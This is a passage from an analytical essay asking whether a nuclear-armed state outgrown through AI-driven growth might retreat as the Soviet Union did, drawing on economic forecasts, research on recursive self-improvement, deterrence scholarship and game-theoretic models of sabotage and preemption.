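Members of a dominant bloc might fear that part of the bloc will later outgrow them. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule against leaving anyone behind.

He replies that the members might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make promises they could not break. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The last reply doesn't apply to the alliance he considers most likely, because no government rules both the United States and the European Union. A smaller member that saw American output racing ahead would have good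 reason to keep trading with China.

### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument is that a country could outgrow the rest by controlling the solar system's energy, even if growth did not speed up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so that country's economy would be far larger than any economy limited to Earth.

A country with 90 per cent of world output could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming space in proportion. Without that claim, other countries would catch up once the leader had reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. If the first to arrive could take everything, a country with 60 per cent of output might end up with more than 90 per cent of the resources. Davidson doesn't claim to know whether a race for space would work that way. Other countries could see what was at stake and might insist on a share while they could still bargain.

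The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though governments disagree about whether a company may own what it extracts there. Seizing the solar system would therefore be harder to present as peaceful competition than economic growth at home would be. It would also require far more industry in space than anyone is close to building, so it matters more for whether a country could stay dominant than for how quickly it could become dominant.

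### What economists expect

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI specialists, forecasters with good records and members of the public. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year.

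The survey also described a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. The economists gave this a 14 per cent chance on average. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of 3.5 per cent a year. If a rival grew by 2.5 per cent a year, a country growing by 3.5 per cent would take 38 years to increase its economy's size relative to the rival's by a factor of 1.45.

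If AI progress is rapid, the economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 per cent, and at 7 per cent the same change in the ratio would take about nine years. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. Published estimates are even further apart. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has modelled an economy with AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year.

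A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the respondents' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Work that still needs people would slow the rest of the economy, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

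In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the rise in output depends heavily on how much work still needs people. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of tasks at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining 10 per cent. Even if tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another, output rises 100-fold. If AI can do only half the tasks, output rises fourfold. A 100-fold rise over ten years is growth of 58 per cent a year, but over fifty years it is less than 10 per cent. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI will be extremely capable and still expect moderate growth, if enough tasks still need people or if businesses and governments adopt AI slowly.

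The forecast of 3.5 per cent nonetheless seems too low for the scenario the economists were asked to imagine. The United States grew that fast in the 1990s with ordinary computers. If robots could do nearly every industrial job faster than people and at no greater cost, adoption would have to be very slow for growth to stay that low until 2050. Past technologies made workers more productive without replacing them, so the history the economists rely on has no close parallel. This lack of precedent is also a reason to distrust predictions of 30 per cent.

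### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A leader in AI would be harder to catch if its best systems helped it build better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which this progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency has been tripling every year, and research effort has grown at roughly the same rate. This suggests that research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, because the easier improvements come first. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency raises a model's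 score by about seven points, so progress accelerates by itself only if seven more points make AI useful enough to triple research effort. They put the threshold at about 15 per cent more research productivity per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has recently risen by about 9 per cent for each point that a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic have since said that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' claim is very likely too high. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per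 cent a point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent jump. If productivity went from double to quadruple over the last five points, the current figure would already be about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

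Researchers are using AI more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the median researcher there spent almost nothing on coding agents in February and about $600 a day by late August. These figures measure what OpenAI puts into AI research assistants and are weak evidence of how much faster its research is going.

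In one public project, contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours of work, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several well-known researchers have said that such agents take only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. If so, progress could speed up for a while and then slow again when those run out.

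A burst of progress would also stall if AI could improve only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each take half of the computing needed to train a model. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for one step, training would be only twice as efficient. Computing power may be another limit, because testing ideas takes large numbers of chips and some of the best algorithms work well only in very large models. Chips cost money and need power stations. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

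Faster AI research might not make the economy grow faster either. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve first at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at the untidy tasks that make up most of an economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. A country could therefore have by far the best AI in the world for some years before its economy became much larger than its rivals'.

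## Whether a nuclear-armed state outgrown through AI would lose, and how fast

If AI gave one country a far larger economy than a nuclear-armed rival, that country might use its wealth to disarm or conquer the rival. Or the rival might keep all its weapons and still give up its position, as Moscow did. Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons is about disarmament and conquest, so it bears only indirectly on whether AI could repeat the Soviet retreat.

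### What growth could not take by force

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon makes the fullest argument that growth alone would not be enough. He argues that even massive growth from AGI would not give a country much ability to take territory from a nuclear-armed state. A poorer state that can still destroy its enemy's cities, like North Korea in his example, can make up for its poverty by running a greater risk of nuclear war.

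AGI could change this only by letting a country destroy its rival's weapons before they were used, or stop almost all of them after launch. Fearon doubts that it could do either, because both tasks involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target. If an operation needed 1,000 independent steps to work, and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the operation would succeed 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent a step it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and at 99.999 per cent, 99 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since real operations have backups and their failures are not independent, but they also suggest that very reliable machines could make a large difference. Fearon's better point is that no leader could know which figure applied without a test.

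He also complains that people credit AGI with any power that physics allows. On that assumption, every defence fails and the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research by force. He proposes instead that there are limits, and that no machine could predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, or whether a war will break out in a given year. In his view, even with AGI, factories and armies would still have to make thousands of small decisions about any new weapon, and quarrel over them.

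Fearon concedes that the first country to exploit AGI in war might seize marginal territory that its rival would not risk a nuclear war to keep. Better targeting might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, for example. In the longer run he expects AI to favour defenders, because an attacker has to cross open ground. He also accepts that if AI weakened a state's deterrent, trying to restore it could be expensive and dangerous.

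His conclusion covers only what a rival can take by force, and nobody took Eastern Europe from the Soviet Union by force. Even if he is completely right about AGI, a nuclear-armed state could still be outcompeted.

### Whether a large enough lead would defeat the deterrent

In his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expected it to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. He compared this with the American lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ground war lasted 100 hours and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost over 3,000.

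Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison offers little evidence about deterrence. On deterrence, Aschenbrenner relies on a list of things superintelligence might make possible, and he hardly discusses how the threatened country would respond.

Pimpale (2026) gives a more specific reason in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that nuclear deterrents have survived because defeating them costs too much, and that AI could change that. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can always defeat a missile defence by buying more missiles. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper for a country with a large lead, while its rivals' costs stayed the same. In his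 example, the leading country's interceptor would then cost $100,000 and its rival's missile would still cost $1 million, so defence would be cheaper than attack.

The example assumes a larger price cut than the forecast does. A tenfold cut would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile. Reaching $100,000 would require a hundredfold cut.

Even a tenfold cut in costs is hard to get from Pimpale's evidence. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold cut, production would also have to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects savings there too, since production includes a lot of engineers' work and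 suppliers charge heavily for testing and development. But savings that large are harder to believe because he says his forecast does not depend on better robots.

His general point is still reasonable, and it extends Long and Green's argument that a deterrent needs constant upkeep. A country that can develop weapons much more cheaply than its rival will eventually make the rival's deterrent very expensive to maintain. How soon this happens depends on whether the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival's AI is only a year or two behind, its missiles, decoys and shelters will get cheaper too.

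### Losing influence and losing everything

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage a country might gain from AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it project power widely and subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. Aschenbrenner and Pimpale argue that a monopoly is possible. Fearon denies that, but his concession about marginal territory allows for a limited form of subnuclear dominance.

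*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes what a rival's subnuclear dominance would mean for the United States if it lost the race to AGI but kept a working nuclear arsenal. Goldstein and Salib argue that it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but would lose "the power to police the globe". It could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and it would tend to lose proxy wars, because the side with better conventional forces usually wins them.

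That resembles the Soviet retreat, except that the Soviet Union gave up Eastern Europe without facing subnuclear dominance. NATO could not have driven the Soviet army out of East Germany without greater losses than it was willing to accept. A loss like the Soviet one therefore requires a smaller lead than anyone in this debate is discussing. It also requires the losing government to decide to give way, which a rival's lead in AI does not guarantee.

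### Whether the threatened state could adapt in time

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the nuclear question depends on whether progress in AI turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, either because AI improves very quickly or because a government is slow to adapt, those states could be vulnerable for a time.

They think the defender usually has the easier task. It does not need the best technology, because many ways of protecting weapons are cheap and simple. An attacker has to be almost certain of destroying all those weapons. It also has to test the new technology, rewrite its plans and persuade its own leaders to risk the country's survival on it. Winter-Levy adds that superior technology does not guarantee that a country gets its way. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and did not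 use them to dictate terms, and it later lost to much weaker enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

The Soviet record on adaptation is mixed. The navy was slow to build quiet submarines, and engineers took four years and four months after Reagan's speech on missile defence to present a full set of countermeasures. If military technology had been advancing at Aschenbrenner's rate of ten years of progress per year, the United States would have made over 40 years' worth in that time. But SDI had not produced a working defence by then either, because large military systems take years to build, whoever designs them.

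Defenders therefore have time to respond to new hardware, because they can see missile defences or sensor networks before they are finished. Winter-Levy is more worried about a sudden improvement in how one side analyses intelligence it already collects, because a rival might not know anything had changed. Even then, a state can do some of the work of protecting its arsenal in advance, since it can make its weapons harder to find before it knows exactly which search method it will face.

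Scholars and policymakers also disagree about how complete the advantage has to be. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons is of little use, since the remainder would still do terrible damage. American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders believe in damage limitation, a lead in AI could make them bolder in a crisis well before it gave them a monopoly. Soviet leaders around 1980 seem to have feared this kind of American boldness.

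### Time to adjust

The Soviet leadership had a long time to respond as rivals outgrew it. Its economic trouble began in the mid-1970s, and its foreign policy became radical only in 1988, about 13 years later. Even Gorbachev tried milder remedies for three years first. The table shows how far a rival would pull ahead over those periods at different growth rates. The first row compares the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress with their general forecast.

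| Yearly growth of leader and follower | Change in the ratio of their outputs after 3 years | After 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% and 2.5% | 1.03 times | 1.13 times |
| 10% and 3% | 1.22 times | 2.4 times |
| 30% and 3% | 2.0 times | 21 times |

If the economists are right, the follower would have about as much time as Moscow had. At the growth rates in the last row, a country that started level with its rival would produce half as much after three years, roughly where the Soviet Union stood in 1985. A government that spent those three years trying other remedies would fall that far behind before it changed course.

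A wide economic gap does not force a government to give way. North Korea has refused to, although South Korea is many times richer. The Soviet case suggests that the final loss can be much faster than the decline before it. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within about six months of the Polish election of June 1989. AI could shorten the decline from decades to a few years, but it could hardly make the last stage much quicker than it was in 1989. How long the government holds out between the two depends on when it decides that it cannot go on, or when its allies decide that it will no longer protect them. Allies might decide first, especially if the leading state can offer them better weapons and cheaper AI.

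### How visible the gap would be

Soviet leaders had poor statistics about their own economy, and the top leadership did not fully accept that the country was in relative decline until about 1982–83. An economic gap caused by AI would be easier to see, because it would involve new factories, power stations and data centres.

A gap in AI itself would be harder to measure. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts detecting an AI breakthrough with detecting the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from that test on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the Soviets had tested a bomb. No comparable detection method exists for AI. Governments may take months or years to agree that a rival has made a breakthrough, and the surprise over DeepSeek suggests that they can also be wrong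 about who is ahead.

Sarah Kreps, who wrote another chapter in Fearon's volume, thinks a long period of this uncertainty would be more dangerous than AGI itself. Soviet officials could misjudge the economic gap for years without much risk of war, but a government that misjudged an AI gap might overlook a real threat to its arsenal or attack because of an imaginary one.

### Access to the leader's technology

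A country behind in AI may find it easier to copy the leader than the Soviet Union did. Soviet agents stole designs that Soviet industry often could not use, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone with enough chips can run once they have it. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the main American algorithms, or the models themselves, unless American laboratories became much more secure.

The country leading in AI may also give some of its technology away. According to the Modern War Institute, the Trump administration supports the open release of American models, largely so that other countries will adopt them instead of Chinese ones. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States had a policy of keeping advanced computers out of the Soviet bloc.

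The follower's position in chips is more like Moscow's. Delaney's essay *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a shortage of computing power might keep China behind even if it had the same models as the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how good its AI is.

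A country also has to put the technology to use, which is where the Soviet Union failed most. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that general technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that adopting them widely often matters more than inventing them. A follower that was good at adopting technology might keep up with a more inventive rival.

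### Whether retreat would look safe

According to the safe-retreat argument, Gorbachev could give up Eastern Europe because his missiles still protected the Soviet Union itself. A state outgrown through AI would lack that assurance if it expected the leading state to defeat its nuclear deterrent later. It would then see giving up an ally as the first of several losses, and might think it safer to hold on.

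The country leading in AI could try to reassure the one it is outgrowing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It identifies two main difficulties. The first, the "power shift" problem, is that a penalty for breaking the promise might look large today but trivial to a government that AI had made much richer and stronger. The second, the "type shift" problem, is that the government's intentions might change, either because new people take office or because power changes what the existing leaders want.

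They conclude that such a promise would be hard to believe if everyone knew that the United States was about to have overwhelming power. More realistically, this would be uncertain, and the promise would be easier to believe. A rival that doubts such power is possible, or expects to catch up later, needs only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than war.

Events after the Soviet retreat have made reassurance harder. Gorbachev had no comparable precedent, but a Russian or Chinese leader today could conclude from NATO's later expansion that a rival's goodwill during a retreat is a poor guide to its policy ten years later.

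### Institutions at home

The Soviet state broke up after its people had stopped fearing it, and AI may make a similar breakup less likely elsewhere. Aschenbrenner, like Hendrycks and his colleagues, expects AI to make surveillance so much more effective that a dictatorship might become almost impossible to overthrow. A government would not need the world's best AI to watch its own citizens, so a country losing the international competition might still benefit.

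Harrison's model of the command economy helps to show why. In the example with invented numbers, the bargain failed because workers wanted at least 16.4 and the dictator would pay only about 14.3. If AI cut his monitoring cost from 12 to a little under 10, he could afford to pay 16.4 and the economy would keep working. This could prevent a sudden failure like the one in 1990, though it would not make the country better at inventing things.

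Chinese leaders have also studied the Soviet collapse closely. In December 2012 Xi Jinping reportedly told party officials that when the Soviet party fell, nobody had been man enough to resist. A party that has drawn that lesson is unlikely to respond to a faster-growing rival by holding contested elections or dismantling its control of industry.

AI could also damage a government from within. Fearon thinks one of its worst effects on national security will be mass subversion, in which states or small groups use it to spread distrust until a society can no longer act together. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against that. But the damage he describes has so far been in the more democratic countries, so the United States might suffer more from it than an authoritarian state that had fallen behind.

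### Conceding or acting early

Soviet leaders watched the West pull ahead for more than a decade and never tried to destroy the source of its growth. That growth came from millions of businesses in dozens of countries, and sabotage could not have stopped it. AI development depends on a much smaller number of data centres and chip factories, so a country that is falling behind has targets it could attack.

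Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if one state tries to gain a monopoly through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, first by spying and covert interference and then, if necessary, by open cyberattacks or even military strikes. Every major power would know this, so none could expect to finish such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and say the leading AI powers are already in it.

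They cite as precedents for such thinking Bertrand Russell's call for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, so these examples show only that people consider preventive action when they fear a rising rival. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 did act on such fears, but neither faced an enemy with nuclear weapons.

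Karl Mueller of RAND, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its actual capabilities. Even if Fearon is right that AGI could not disarm a nuclear power, a government that thought otherwise might attack to avoid being disarmed. Mueller adds that threats of retaliation work less well against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

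How tempting prevention is depends on how much the follower expects to lose. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which following is close to hopeless. Two countries choose when to deploy AGI. With probability π it is safe and worth V, and the country that deployed second gets a share S of that value. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Deploying it costs I. The payoffs are:

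- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both countries suffer the catastrophe equally, so the loss from it, D, doesn't affect whether either prefers leading to following. A country prefers to lead once V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π). But deploying AGI is worth the risk in itself only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a country in it deploys AGI at an expected loss to stop its rival from getting it first. The table shows these values for I = 1, D = 10 and π = 0.5.

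| Follower's share, S | A country prefers to lead if V is above | Deployment is worth the risk if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 45% | 20 | 21.8 |
| 50% | Never | 24 |

The suicide region is wide when the follower gets nothing and nearly disappears when it gets 45 per cent. Tan sets S, the follower's payoff, at about zero because he assumes, without deriving it, that the first country with AGI would dominate the other in every field. His claim that the follower has no credible second strike depends on the same assumption, so the model cannot be evidence that AGI would defeat a nuclear deterrent.

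Tan also interprets a payoff of about zero in two different ways. When he compares the race with a nuclear standoff, he treats it as survival. In the AGI race, a follower with no share gets zero if the AGI is safe, but he describes this as complete domination. S measures only the follower's share of the new wealth. The model has no term for the territory and independence the follower already has, which a nuclear arsenal is supposed to protect. It also doesn't include sabotage as an option for the follower.

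Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage or force to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's guesses, and he treats them as largely independent. He thinks China might hold back because it would fear escalation, might hope to catch up, and would find no obvious moment to act in a race that advances by small steps.

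A simple inequality shows what the decision depends on. Let *q* be the chance that the leader would otherwise end the follower's independence, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and *e* the chance that sabotage would lead to nuclear war. If nuclear war is *n* times as bad as losing independence, sabotage makes sense only if

e < qs/n

With *q* and *s* at 50 per cent and *n* at 2, the follower would accept up to a 12.5 per cent risk of nuclear war. If a more secure arsenal or more trust in the leader lowered *q* to 10 per cent, the limit would fall to 2.5 per cent. This supports Patell and Guest's point that even partial reassurance can help. The calculation also suggests that a worried state would begin with quiet sabotage, which is less likely to start a war than a missile strike.

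A nuclear-armed state outgrown through AI would probably try other options before conceding anything important. It could copy the leader's AI, and it could enlarge its arsenal or hide it better, as Moscow did in the 1970s and 1980s. If those failed, it might give up distant commitments first and keep the ones near its borders, roughly as General Gareev wanted the Soviet Union to do.

The outgrown state could also negotiate. Pimpale doubts that a leading state would sign a treaty limiting its own advantage, because only the follower would gain. But Delaney argues that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own, and that the United States might prefer mutual limits to continued attacks. The START talks suggest that a follower should not wait long to propose such a deal, since Gorbachev had little left to bargain with by the time they ended.
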